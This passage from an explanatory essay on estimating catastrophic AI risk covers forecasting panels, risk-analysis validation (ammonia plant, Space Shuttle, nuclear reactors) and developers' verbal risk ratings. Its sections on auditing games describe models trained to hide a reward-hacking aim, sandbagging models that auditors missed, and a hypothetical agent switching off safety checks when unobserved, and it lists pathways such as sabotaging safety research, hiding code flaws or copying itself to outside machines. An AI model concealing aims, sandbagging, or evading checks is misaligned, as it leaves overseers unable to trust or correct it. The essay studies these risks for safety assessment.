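On these questions the panel was better calibrated than the Metaculus forecasters, mainly because it gave fewer extreme probabilities. Barrett and colleagues consider the comparison unfair to their panel because the Metaculus forecasters could use months of later news. The result is encouraging, but a forecaster can achieve good calibration by giving probabilities near 50%, and a safety case needs probabilities close to zero.

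The weights are also questionable because, unlike those in Cooke's method, they reward consistency rather than accuracy. A copy that repeats the same wrong answer five times gets a high weight. And 50 copies are not equivalent to 50 experts. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of 0.8, averaging all 50 reduces the error about as much as averaging 1.24 independent forecasters.

Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel about eight defeaters for a cyberattack safety case. The panel gave seven of them probabilities between 62% and 73%, and gave 19% to the eighth, that models scheme and get around their safety training. Over ten repetitions the answers varied by only 4 to 7 percentage points, so the method is repeatable. Its accuracy can't be checked because nobody knows the true answers.

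### A weekly forecast of catastrophe

By September 2026 the models were much stronger, and the Forecasting Research Institute launched a public dashboard of catastrophe forecasts made entirely by AI. *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) explains that each model does its own web searches every week, reads the sources it chooses, and submits its probabilities with a short rationale. The dashboard shows the median of four models' forecasts. At launch the models were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. Their errors may well be related because only two companies made them.

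The dashboard defines a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the models' first published forecasts of an AI-caused catastrophe were higher than those of a panel of human experts, who had answered a similar question a few months earlier.

| AI-caused catastrophe by the end of | Four AI models (median) | Human experts |
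|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

The individual models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The median for the next 12 months was 0.01%, so the forecast for 2030 implies that the average yearly risk after those 12 months is about 14 times as high. These forecasts are consistent if AI improves quickly, but this means the risk forecast depends on a forecast of AI progress, which people and models have both tended to get wrong. When each model assumed faster progress over the next six months than it had predicted, its forecast for 2030 was about 1.4 times as high.

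The institute's main evidence of accuracy is ForecastBench, its test of AI forecasters on questions that resolve within a reasonable time. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reported that superforecasters were still ahead of AI forecasters. By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. One system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

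Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objections are reasonable. The human forecasters made their predictions in July 2024 and worked largely alone, although superforecasters do better in teams and with regular updates. Forecasts from an earlier model, GPT-4.5, also had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown, so it may have mostly copied them.

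A tournament with current human forecasters supports the claim that bots nearly match them. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to be statistically significant. A year earlier, the professionals had won by about 20 points. The top systems in these tests are usually built specially for forecasting, but Alexander estimates that general models like those on the dashboard are only about six months behind.

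### From ordinary questions to catastrophes

Some forecasting skill carries over to unfamiliar subjects. Superforecasters predicted the results of the virus laboratory trial better than virologists did, with median forecasts of 8% and 16% against the virologists' 30% and 40%. But the superforecasters were estimating how often beginners would succeed, and successes were common enough to count.

The same survey asked for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median forecast was 0.3%, and the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. The 15 people who had predicted the trial best still disagreed widely about the outbreak. Their median was 0.18%, and the middle half of their forecasts ran from 0.01% to 0.725%, a factor of more than 70. After learning the trial's results, the 65 people who answered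 again lowered their median from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues found that the range narrowed notably after people saw the results and each other's forecasts, but people can also converge on a wrong answer.

There are also statistical reasons for doubt. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) cites work showing that forecasts can pass standard calibration checks and still be unreliable for extreme events. It discusses training forecasting models with an added penalty for errors about extremes, but this requires a record of extremes to train on. *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events* reviews expert judgement, statistical forecasting, Delphi and prediction markets, and finds fundamental weaknesses in all of them.

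Forecasting skill may not carry over from one AI question to another. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that people who predicted AI's technical progress well did much worse on politics and culture. Forecasting a catastrophe requires both kinds of knowledge, because the outcome also depends on how governments and companies respond. Questions about the effect of a policy are harder still. Alexander reports that in Forecasting Research Institute tests about a year earlier, language models did significantly worse on conditional questions (how likely is one event if another happens?) than on ordinary ones.

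### Are such probabilities worth having?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not act on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, but extinction by AI has no such reference class. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts because they understand the physics, but no comparable theory exists for AI. Estimates of extinction risk from AI therefore rest on personal judgement, and they vary enormously. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of this risk by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%, and the superforecasters' median was 0.38%.

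Discussion doesn't reliably close gaps between people's estimates. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a track record can't show whose low probabilities to trust. In the invented table above, changing the bottom 20 forecasts from 0.1% to 1% would worsen the Brier score by only 0.00001. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports less than 1%. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts for the better forecaster to have a 95% chance of scoring better with the Brier score, and a hundred million with a logarithmic score.

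Those figures assume that the two people forecast different events. If they answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough with either score. Only about 1,000 of those would concern events with a true probability below 1%, so a test using only such questions is at least conceivable. But the number of questions needed grows as the probabilities fall. Detecting a forecaster who never goes below 1 in 10,000 would take about 100,000 questions about events rarer than that. For the probabilities that matter in most safety cases, Narayanan and Kapoor are right in practice.

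They are more hopeful about forecasts of AI milestones, such as benchmark scores. Forecasters have since predicted those milestones badly, but people could see the errors within months and correct them. Todd says his own forecasts improved after 2025 for this reason.

The usual reply is that decisions imply probabilities anyway. Suppose an extra offline copy of the backups would cost the cloud agent's owner $50,000 a year and would prevent a $1 billion outage. A company that cares only about expected cost and refuses to pay acts as if the yearly risk were below 1 in 20,000. Governments' decisions imply probabilities in the same way. One reader pointed out that Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say restricting AI would probably increase the risk, which is hard to know if nobody can estimate the risk.

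Writing down the implied probability lets other people challenge it, but as with P(X|not A), needing a number doesn't make it accurate. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) objects that when a scientist at an AI company says "10%", the public assumes evidence supports it, and he would prefer warnings in words. The psychologist Barbara Mellers told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that using words, or too few categories, makes geopolitical forecasts less accurate. Her co-author Jeffrey Friedman added that the benefit of precise numbers was especially large for very rare events such as mass atrocities. However, unlike extinction, mass atrocities happen often enough worldwide for researchers to score forecasts of them.

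Narayanan and Kapoor worried about high estimates because activists use them to argue for restrictions, and put the burden of proof on whoever wants the restriction. In a safety case, the developer has the burden of proof and uses a low estimate to argue for release, so their objections count against the low estimate. If a panel's estimate of 1% is too poorly supported to justify restricting AI, so is a panel's estimate of 1 in a million when it is used to justify release.

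The cloud agent's developer can still use a panel for the parts of the estimate that will be checked. It could ask engineers and language models how many of the next 300 planted changes will get past the automatic checks, then run the trial and give more weight to the panelists whose predictions were closest. For the 0.5% chance of a billion-dollar outage, it could ask the panel for a range and their reasons. If the top of the range is 5%, the yearly risk could be as high as 1 in 1,000, and the developer has to show why the 5% figure is wrong or add another safeguard.

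## Checking risk scores against tests and outcomes

The cloud agent's developer multiplied figures from server logs, trials and expert opinion to estimate a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of a billion-dollar outage. Nobody can wait long enough to see whether such outages are that rare, but the developer can check the estimate in other ways, each of which catches different mistakes.

| Check | What the developer does | What it can miss |
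|---|---|---|
| Repeat assessment | Has a second team estimate the risk from the same documents | Mistakes that both teams make |
| Known-answer test | Applies its method to a case whose true answer it already knows | Differences between the test case and the real one |
| Intermediate steps | Compares the predicted number of harmful changes with the actual number | Errors in steps too rare to count, and paths left out of the model |
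| Near misses | Studies failures that a later safeguard stopped | Disasters that give no warning |
| Outcomes | Compares predicted outages with actual ones | Almost any error, if outages are rare enough |

Engineers seldom validate their risk analyses. Goerlandt, Khakzad and Reniers (2017), in *Validity and validation of safety-related quantitative risk analysis*, note that several industries use such analysis widely, but that much less research examines whether it is valid. Rae, Alexander and McDermid (2014), in *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball*, searched for evidence on three claims about quantitative risk analysis. They concluded that the final numbers are not accurate enough to base decisions on. They found no proper test of whether putting numbers on risks improves safety more than similar work without numbers. They thought it plausible that the analysis is of some use, and they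 believe that, done well, it probably helps people design safer systems, but they say they can't show this.

The closer an estimate is to the limit, the more accurate it must be. The developer's original estimate was 1 in 20,000 against a limit of 1 in 10,000, so if it was too low by more than a factor of two, the true risk was over the limit. Rae and colleagues also list a result that exactly meets an outside target among the flaws that can undermine an analysis. The developer's later estimate of 1 in 10,000 exactly meets the limit, so a reviewer should ask whether anyone adjusted the inputs to reach it.

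### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

The case against accuracy is based on exercises in which several teams assessed the same plant. A method can't be accurate if competent people who use it get very different answers. The teams' estimates often differed by a factor of more than 1,000, and sometimes by as much as a million.

Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002), in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*, describe one of them, the European ASSURANCE project. Between 1998 and 2001, seven teams assessed an ammonia store that supplied a fertiliser factory. They worked from the same documents and could visit the site once. Six of the teams calculated how often each of 11 failures would happen. The organisers then found that the teams had made different assumptions about the plant, so they fixed some of these and had the teams calculate again. Here are five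 of the failures:

| Failure | Highest estimate divided by lowest, at first | The same ratio with shared assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Rupture of a 10-inch pipe | 20,000 | 6 |
| Major leak from the 8-inch feed pipe | 42 | 26 |
| Ship breaks away from its unloading arm | 1,400 | 600 |
| Truck breaks away from its unloading arm | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Rupture of a truck's tank | 150 | 3,100 |

Much of the disagreement about the 10-inch pipe arose because the teams assumed different lengths and hours of use. The lengths ranged from 10 to 900 metres, and one team assumed that the pipe was in use for 20 hours a year while others assumed it was always in use. Once the teams used the same length and hours, their estimates differed by only a factor of six. They evidently used similar failure rates for a given piece of pipe, though these rates could all be wrong.

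One team's estimate for failure of the truck's unloading arm was far above the rest. The team had split the failure into four causes, found published data for only one, and guessed the other three, which made up most of the total. Without that team's estimate, the highest is 40 times the lowest. Lauridsen and colleagues call the team's figure exceptionally pessimistic, and it may be. But a team that includes a real cause, such as a truck moving off too early, and guesses its likelihood could be closer to the truth than teams that have data but leave that cause out.

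Shared assumptions do not always reduce disagreement. For the truck tank, the disagreement grew because one team raised its estimate more than 600-fold, moving this failure from last to fourth in its ranking of 11 failures by likelihood.

Before the recalculation, the six teams had agreed much better on the order of the failures than on their frequencies. This supports using risk models to decide what to fix first. But the seventh team got a very different order with a different method, which counted how many independent faults would have to occur together to cause an accident. It ranked a ship breaking away from its arm among the least likely failures, while four of the six other teams had ranked it the most likely. Lauridsen and colleagues point out that the number of barriers means little without a judgement of how good each one is. The cloud agent's developer could make the same mistake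 by counting the checks and the undo tool as two barriers without asking how often each fails.

The teams also disagreed about severity. For a ruptured ship's tank, their estimates of how far away the gas could still kill 1% of people ranged from 185 to 3,100 metres. Nobody knew how much of the ammonia would evaporate from the water, and the teams' figures ranged from 8% to 60%. For the big refrigerated tank, the estimates differed because the teams interpreted "catastrophic rupture" differently. Some assumed that all the ammonia would escape into the air at once, others that an outer concrete wall would hold the liquid, and one that there would be a hole in 40% of the roof. A canonical example would have removed that disagreement before the teams began their calculations.

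In an earlier exercise that Lauridsen and colleagues cite, each team gave an error range for its own estimate, and these ranges were much narrower than the spread between the teams' estimates. A developer that reports only its own range is therefore likely to understate the uncertainty.

A second team's estimate for the cloud agent would be useful if the team worked from the raw documents and gave a figure for each step. If the first team thinks the checks miss 1% of harmful changes and the second thinks 10%, they can find out why they differ and perhaps run a trial. But if the developer tells both teams that the undo tool will work during an outage, they may agree on a figure that is ten times too low.

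### The Space Shuttle

The Shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011, and NASA lost two vehicles with their crews: Challenger on the 25th flight and Columbia on the 113th. The loss rate was therefore about 1 in 68 flights. Few other systems have both a long series of published risk estimates and enough disasters to test them. Feynman's *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on Challenger, records what NASA's managers and engineers believed the risk to be in 1986. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, by Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, collects the formal estimates.

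| Date | Basis | Chance of disaster per flight |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Consultants' engineering judgement | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 1983 | Consultants' analysis of failure data | About 1 in 35 |
| 1986 | NASA managers | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 1986 | Working engineers | About 1 in 100 |
| 1995 | Risk model of part of the vehicle | 1 in 131 |
| 1998 | Similar model | 1 in 234 |
| 2003–2010 | Models of the full vehicle | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |

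The managers' figure implied one expected loss in almost 300 years of daily launches. If it had been right, the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been about one in a million, compared with 39% at the engineers' figure of 1 in 100. The record therefore rules out the managers' estimate, but it doesn't give a precise value for the true average, because two losses in 135 flights are compatible with average loss rates from about 1 in 19 to 1 in 560.

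The managers had better evidence available. The range safety officer, responsible for protecting the public during launches, had found that 121 of nearly 2,900 solid-fuel rockets had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 more reasonable for mature rockets, and perhaps slightly under 1 in 100 with special care. NASA officials replied that those rockets carried no crew. They also mistook a safety requirement for an estimate, arguing that for a crewed vehicle "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0".

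NASA later used its full model to work out what the risk had been on earlier flights, given everything it had since learned. Benjamin and colleagues report 1 in 12 for the first flight. A news story reproduced on collectSPACE gives the results of an internal NASA study as 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for the next 16. On those figures, the chance that the first 24 flights would all succeed was only 7%. NASA had been lucky, and its managers took the luck as evidence of safety. (By the rule of three, 24 flights without a loss show only that the risk is probably below 1 in 8.)

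The close match between the last row of the table and the actual 1 in 68 is weaker evidence for the models than it looks, because their builders already knew about Challenger and Columbia and were fitting a known result. A fair test would use a model finished before the events it predicts. By that standard, the best early estimate came from the consultants who examined failure data in 1983, and the more elaborate 1998 model did worse.

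Benjamin and colleagues also asked how much risk a careful assessment would have missed just before the Challenger accident. They took the hindsight model and lowered the risks from booster failure and falling foam to their levels after NASA had dealt with them. The real risk was about five times this reduced estimate. NASA knew that the boosters' seals could fail in the cold and that foam could damage the vehicle, but it greatly underestimated both dangers.

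Other new rockets had similar trouble. Across 19 families of launch vehicle that first flew between 1957 and 1998, 28% of the recorded first five launches failed, compared with 7% of all launches up to 1999. Cross and Vesely, in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, explain that risk models typically describe a mature vehicle whose early faults have largely been removed through testing and flight experience. A developer could make the same mistake by scoring the cloud agent as it will be after a year of corrections, then using that score to justify deploying it on the first day.

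However, experience alone doesn't reduce risk. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found that the Shuttle became hardly any safer during its first 25 flights, because nobody had fixed the main dangers. The risk then fell in steps, mostly after accidents, and sometimes it rose. When NASA had to stop using Freon to apply the foam, more debris struck the vehicle and the estimated risk went up by about 80%. A score that matched the earlier flight record would then have been wrong.

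### Reading near misses correctly

Near misses are more common than disasters, so they can reveal a problem earlier, but only if people treat them as warnings. Hot gas had eroded some of the rubber seals in the Shuttle's boosters on flights before Challenger. On one flight, the erosion reached a third of a seal's radius. Officials said this left a safety factor of three, because a seal in an experiment had failed only when cut a full radius deep. Feynman objected that the designers had never meant the seals to erode at all. He wrote that if a bridge's beam cracks a third of the way through under normal load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing.

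NASA also changed what counted as a failure. The FAA treated a cracked turbine blade as a failed blade. NASA counted only blades that broke completely, so it could say that no engine had failed. The cloud agent's developer could do the same by deciding, after the first few incidents, that a change is "harmful" only if customers notice. The developer should write down the definition before the agent starts work and count every change that meets it, including those the checks stop.

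Feynman's own estimate for the main engines was rough, but it shows what one can learn from counting smaller failures. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 of them in the first half. Engineers had fixed many of the causes, so he guessed that there would be at least one new surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. A mission used each engine for about 500 seconds, so one failure in that time meant a risk of about 1 in 500 per engine per mission. NASA's managers claimed 1 in 100,000.

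Analysts can also include near misses formally in a calculation. Apostolakis and Mosleh (1979), in *Expert Opinion and Statistical Evidence*, estimated the frequency of reactor core melts from a record that included near misses, then used Bayes' theorem to combine the result with an expert estimate. The difficult part is deciding what fraction of an accident each near miss should count as.

A causal model makes this easier because each near miss tests a particular step. Suppose the cloud agent makes ten harmful changes, the automatic checks stop seven, and engineers undo the other three before anyone loses money. The safeguards prevented any loss, but the model assumes that the checks miss only 1% of harmful changes. At that rate, the chance of three or more misses in ten is about 1 in 9,000. The developer should conclude, without waiting for an outage, that the 1% is wrong.

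### Counting core melts

Analysts can compare risk predictions for nuclear power with thousands of reactor-years of experience (one reactor-year is one reactor running for a year), but they still disagree about the result. The 1975 Reactor Safety Study predicted one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,080 reactor-years and had three accidents with core melting: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Benjamin and colleagues therefore estimated the actual rate at about one core melt per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the prediction.

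Other sources find a much larger gap. *General Conclusions*, a chapter of a book on nuclear risk, counts 11 core melts in 14,400 reactor-years, or about 1 per 1,300 reactor-years, while the industry's own assessments give between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. In *How Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents?*, Escobar Rangel and Lévêque compare an observed rate of 1 in 1,450 with a predicted rate of 1 in 50,000, which differ by a factor of 34.

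Much of the difference comes from what each analyst counts. Longer lists include partial melts at early reactors, such as Chapelcross in Scotland in 1967 and Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980. Analysts who compile these lists also count Fukushima as three melted cores, while Benjamin and colleagues count it once because it had one initiating event. Counting cores is appropriate for estimating the chance that a given reactor will melt, while counting events is appropriate for estimating how often a nuclear disaster will happen. If all 50 copies of a company's cloud agent make the same harmful change on the same day, the company likewise has to choose whether to count one event or 50.

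The comparison also mixes reactor designs, since the Reactor Safety Study covered American reactors and the record includes Chernobyl, which had a Soviet design. Even with an agreed count, three accidents are too few to estimate the rate precisely. They are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 1,700 to 1 in 24,000, which just includes the study's 1975 prediction of 1 in 20,000. If the true rate were 1 in 50,000, however, the chance of three or more accidents in that time would be under 0.4%. The record is therefore fairly strong evidence against a rate of 1 in 50,000, at least as an average for the world's reactors, but only weak evidence against the 1975 prediction.

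Benjamin and colleagues then looked at causes and considered only Fukushima to be the result of a known type of risk. At Three Mile Island, operators lacked instruments that would have shown them what was happening, and the study had not allowed for this. At Chernobyl, operators took harmful actions of a kind that risk analyses of the time left out. Without those two accidents, the rate is about 1 in 15,000, close to the prediction. This is weak evidence that the study got its known risks right, because a single accident would also fit a true rate of 1 in 2,700 or 1 in 600,000. But the two excluded accidents show how a model can have reasonable numbers for every path it contains and still give a total that is too low.

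Bizet and Lévêque (2016), in *Bayesian and non Bayesian assessments of the risks of nuclear accidents*, found no agreement among published estimates. They show why this matters using a fleet of 400 reactors. A 1 in 10,000 chance of a major accident per reactor-year means one about every 25 years, while a 1 in a million chance means one every 2,500 years. A few decades of operating a large fleet can begin to distinguish between the two, but the owner of a single plant would learn almost nothing from its own record.

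### What the company can count

The company can't test the cloud agent's yearly risk of disaster against its own record, because ten years without a billion-dollar outage would be likely even if the risk were far above the limit. But the model also predicts two harmful changes per year before the checks are applied, and the company can count those.

A large error in that figure would show up quickly. If the agent made 20 harmful changes a year, the company would almost certainly see six or more in the first year. If the true average were two, the chance of that would be only 1.7%. A smaller error takes longer to find. Over five years the model predicts ten harmful changes, and the developer might decide in advance to reject the model if there are 16 or more. It would have a 5% chance of rejecting a correct model and an 84% chance of catching an agent that makes twice as many harmful changes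 as predicted. The company will probably have replaced the agent several times by then, so in practice this check can find errors of a factor of five or ten but not of two.

The count of harmful changes has to be complete, but some do little damage at first and may go unnoticed. To estimate how many it overlooks, the company could add 50 invented harmful changes to a copy of the logs and ask reviewers to find everything harmful. Suppose that in four years of logs they find 40 of the 50 planted changes and eight real ones. If real changes are as easy to find as planted ones, the reviewers found 80% of them, and there were ten in all. If real changes are only half as easy to find, the reviewers found 40% of them, and there were 20. The model predicted eight for those four years, so the raw count would match the prediction even if the agent had made 20 harmful changes, two and a half times as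 many as predicted.

Records from more customers would help more than additional years of records from one. If 1,000 companies of the same size used the agent and shared their records, the model would predict 2,000 harmful changes a year, with 20 getting past the checks. If the checks missed 10% of harmful changes instead of 1%, 200 would get past, and the difference would be clear within weeks. The last step, in which a missed change spreads into a billion-dollar outage, would still be too rare to check, with one outage expected every ten years. Pooled records would also include near misses at companies whose networks differ from those in the developer's simulations, and might reveal a path to an outage that the model omits.

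For most AI risks, nobody has collected records like these. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that there is too little data on harm clearly linked to AI to validate their risk models properly. They make a partial exception for biological weapons, where the lack of attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on the risk. They also argue that numerical predictions are much easier to prove wrong than vague ones, such as a "significant" rise in damage. If a model predicts a tenfold rise and the yearly figures show no change, analysts know they have to review the model. This is a real advantage, but only for harms that happen often enough to appear in yearly figures.

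### Models with planted flaws

Counting mistakes can also miss a hidden flaw. If the agent has learned to switch off safety checks when nobody is watching, its log of ordinary mistakes may look fine. Developers look for hidden flaws by auditing the model, which means questioning it, testing it and sometimes examining its internal workings. The more often audits find flaws that exist, the more an audit that finds nothing should lower the estimated risk.

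Researchers test this with auditing games, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden flaw and other people, who don't know what it is, try to find it. *AuditBench* (2026) describes two such games from 2025. In an Anthropic study, three of four teams discovered that a model had a hidden aim of reward hacking, or getting high scores in training without doing what its trainers wanted. In the other game, auditors who could only exchange messages with the models failed to identify those that were sandbagging, or deliberately doing worse on tests.

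Three of the four teams succeeded, which is encouraging, but such a small sample is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between 19% and 99%. All four teams also examined the same flaw, so the result is weak evidence of how they would do with another. Running more games with people is slow because, as *AuditBench* points out, auditors have to be available and can't play again once they have learned the answer. The benchmark therefore provides models with planted flaws, so that researchers can compare auditing tools across different flaws and different ways of training them into a model.

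The failure in the sandbagging game is probably the more useful result. The auditors missed what the researchers had planted, so a clean result from an outside assessor with the same limited access isn't strong evidence that a model is not sandbagging. A success is harder to interpret, because real flaws may be harder to find than planted ones.

### Are planted flaws like natural ones?

A model that admits its flaw when asked is a poor substitute for one that hides it, and is easy for auditors to catch. Researchers in the Anthropic study therefore trained the model not to reveal its aim. *AuditBench* extends this to more flaws and varies how strongly the models resist questioning. This makes the test harder, but people still trained the concealment in, and they could only train the model against questions they had thought of. A model that had learned by itself to conceal an aim might do it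 differently.

Researchers also can't plant a flaw they haven't thought of, so a test set of planted flaws will leave out any kind that nobody has foreseen. How a flaw arises may also affect how easy it is to find. A planted flaw usually comes from extra training on a finished model, which might leave traces that an auditing tool can detect. A natural flaw could develop gradually alongside the model's useful abilities and be harder to separate from them. It could also be easier to find, since nobody has tried to hide it. Too few natural flaws have been confirmed so far to tell whether they are more often harder or easier to find than planted ones.

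A difference between how often audits catch planted flaws and natural ones could change the conclusion of a safety case. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that the cloud agent has a dangerous hidden flaw, and an audit that never raises false alarms finds nothing. If audits catch 75% of such flaws, the chance that the agent has one falls to 2.7%. If they catch 75% of planted flaws but only 30% of natural ones, the chance falls only to 7.2%. The 10% starting estimate matters just as much, and an auditing game provides no evidence for it because the researchers planted the flaw themselves.

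Tests of auditors also need to measure false alarms, because auditors who know that a model has a planted flaw will keep looking until they find something odd. The cloud agent's developer could train ten copies of the agent to switch off a safety check that blocks their task, leave ten others unaltered, and give auditors all 20 in random order without saying how many are flawed. If the auditors flag eight of the flawed copies but also five of the unaltered ones, a flag is weak evidence of a flaw, and the developer will be tempted to dismiss the next one.

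The developer can also collect natural cases. Whenever someone discovers a real flaw in a version of the agent that had passed its audit, the developer can give that version to new auditors who haven't heard about the flaw. This would show whether the first audit was unlucky or the method can't find flaws of that kind. Such cases will accumulate slowly and include only flaws that somebody eventually noticed.

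## How frontier AI developers state and defend risk levels

The cloud agent's developer claims a risk below 1 in 10,000 a year, so a critic can recalculate the figure and dispute each step. Anthropic publishes long risk reports about its models but states its conclusions in words such as "low". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed parts of these reports and agreed with the ratings it examined, though partly for reasons Anthropic hadn't given.

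### From "very low" to "low"

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) concluded that the risk of misaligned models contributing to a later catastrophe was very low but "not fully negligible". Anthropic has rated this risk several times since.

| Date | Occasion | Rating of misalignment risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Pilot report on the models of summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
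| February 2026 | Risk report, mainly on Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Update for Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | System card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | "Low", corrected to "very low" |
| August 2026 | Risk report on Mythos 5 and an internal "Model 2" | Low |

The June correction shows how easily people can confuse such ratings. Anthropic wrote in the system card's summary that its assessment "remains that risk is low", although the previous rating had been "very low". Anthropic corrected the summary on 25 June to match the body of the document. Readers outside Anthropic can't tell how large the error was, as they could if an engineer had written 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000.

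Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents to explain the August change, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report by the blogger thezvi, adds that Anthropic thought its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low" but chose "low" because it had become less certain.

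That is a reasonable way to rate a risk. If a developer becomes less sure that its argument is sound, Ord and colleagues' formula gives a higher overall probability of disaster, even if the argument itself hasn't changed. But a reader who sees only the word "low" can't tell whether the models became more dangerous or the company became less confident. In February, Anthropic had stated risk and uncertainty separately in its rating for new types of chemical and biological weapons: "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

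Most press coverage led with the misalignment rating. The Next Web considered the report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons more serious, because the chapter disclosed that the filters had been off for contractors.

### What "low" means

Anthropic's February report covers four kinds of risk. The company rated both sabotage by its models and known types of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", automated research "very low", and new types of weapons "low". Directly below the table of ratings, it writes that risks are "low for each" of the four. The company therefore uses "low" both as a specific rating and as a general description of all the ratings.

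The ratings have no probabilities attached. The nearest thing to one is a footnote about severity, which says that the kinds of sabotage Anthropic worries about could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by, for example, 50% or more. That increase is relative to a starting likelihood that the report doesn't give. A 50% increase would add 1 in 200 to a likelihood of 1 in 100, but only 1 in 20,000 to a likelihood of 1 in 10,000.

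Anthropic doesn't put a figure on "catastrophic" either. It uses the word "in its plain meaning" and deals with legal definitions in separate documents. California's law on frontier AI counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of property damage. The cloud agent's billion-dollar outage would come close to meeting that definition, though most of its cost would be lost business. The outage would be far less severe than the harms to civilisation that Anthropic describes.

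Anthropic also distinguishes the risk that its own models add from the risk there would be if every AI developer had similar models and practices. In doing so, it answers a question about baselines that many developers leave open. But it describes both risks as "very low but not negligible". If ten companies each posed the same separate risk, the total would be about ten times the risk from one, and the scale is evidently too coarse to show the difference.

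No strict definition separates "very low", "low" and "medium", as thezvi points out. He is inclined to call the misalignment risk "medium". He and Anthropic may disagree about the danger, or they may have the same probability in mind and use different words for it.

The ratings provide a rough set of reference points. Anthropic considers Mythos Preview riskier than Opus 4.6, and its August 2026 models riskier still. This gives the order of the models but not how much riskier one is than another. Anthropic can also revise a rating, as it did when it later raised its February rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons.

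### Eight claims about misalignment

The August report has a more formal argument than the February one. Anthropic defines the risk as the total expected harm from misaligned behaviour that nobody prevents. It lists eight pathways to catastrophe, such as a model sabotaging safety research, hiding flaws in computer code or copying itself to outside machines. For misalignment that arises by accident and acts through one of these pathways, the company multiplies three factors:

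risk = chance that the misalignment exists × harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

It does this for three kinds of misalignment and adds the results. The factors are words too.

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Harm if it does | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because Anthropic has seen examples | Low | Low |
| Unknown and severe, in many situations | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
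| Unknown and severe, only in particular situations | Low, for chance and harm combined | – | Low |

Of the report's eight claims, Claims 2 to 6 fill in this table. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to plan and carry out harmful actions without leaving evidence that Anthropic would notice. Claim 7 is that the list of eight pathways is sufficient. Claim 8 is that the risk of someone deliberately making a model misaligned is low.

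The equation is correct and helps a reader see which judgement to question, but verbal ratings can't be multiplied. If harm in the first row is counted as a fraction of a full catastrophe, and "low" can mean anything from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, then "low" times "low" can be anything from 1 in a million to 1 in 100. A company could call either figure "low" or "very low".

Verbal risk levels can sometimes be added, and doing so exposes a problem here. thezvi points out that if the risk from deliberate misalignment alone is "low", as Claim 8 has it, the total can't be lower than that. The arguments therefore can't support a total of "very low", whatever Anthropic concluded from the rest of them. He also doubts that Claim 7 helps much. A company's success with eight dangers it listed and prepared for is weak evidence about a danger it didn't think of. Murray and colleagues left the same gap in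 their fault trees when they set the "leak" term to zero.

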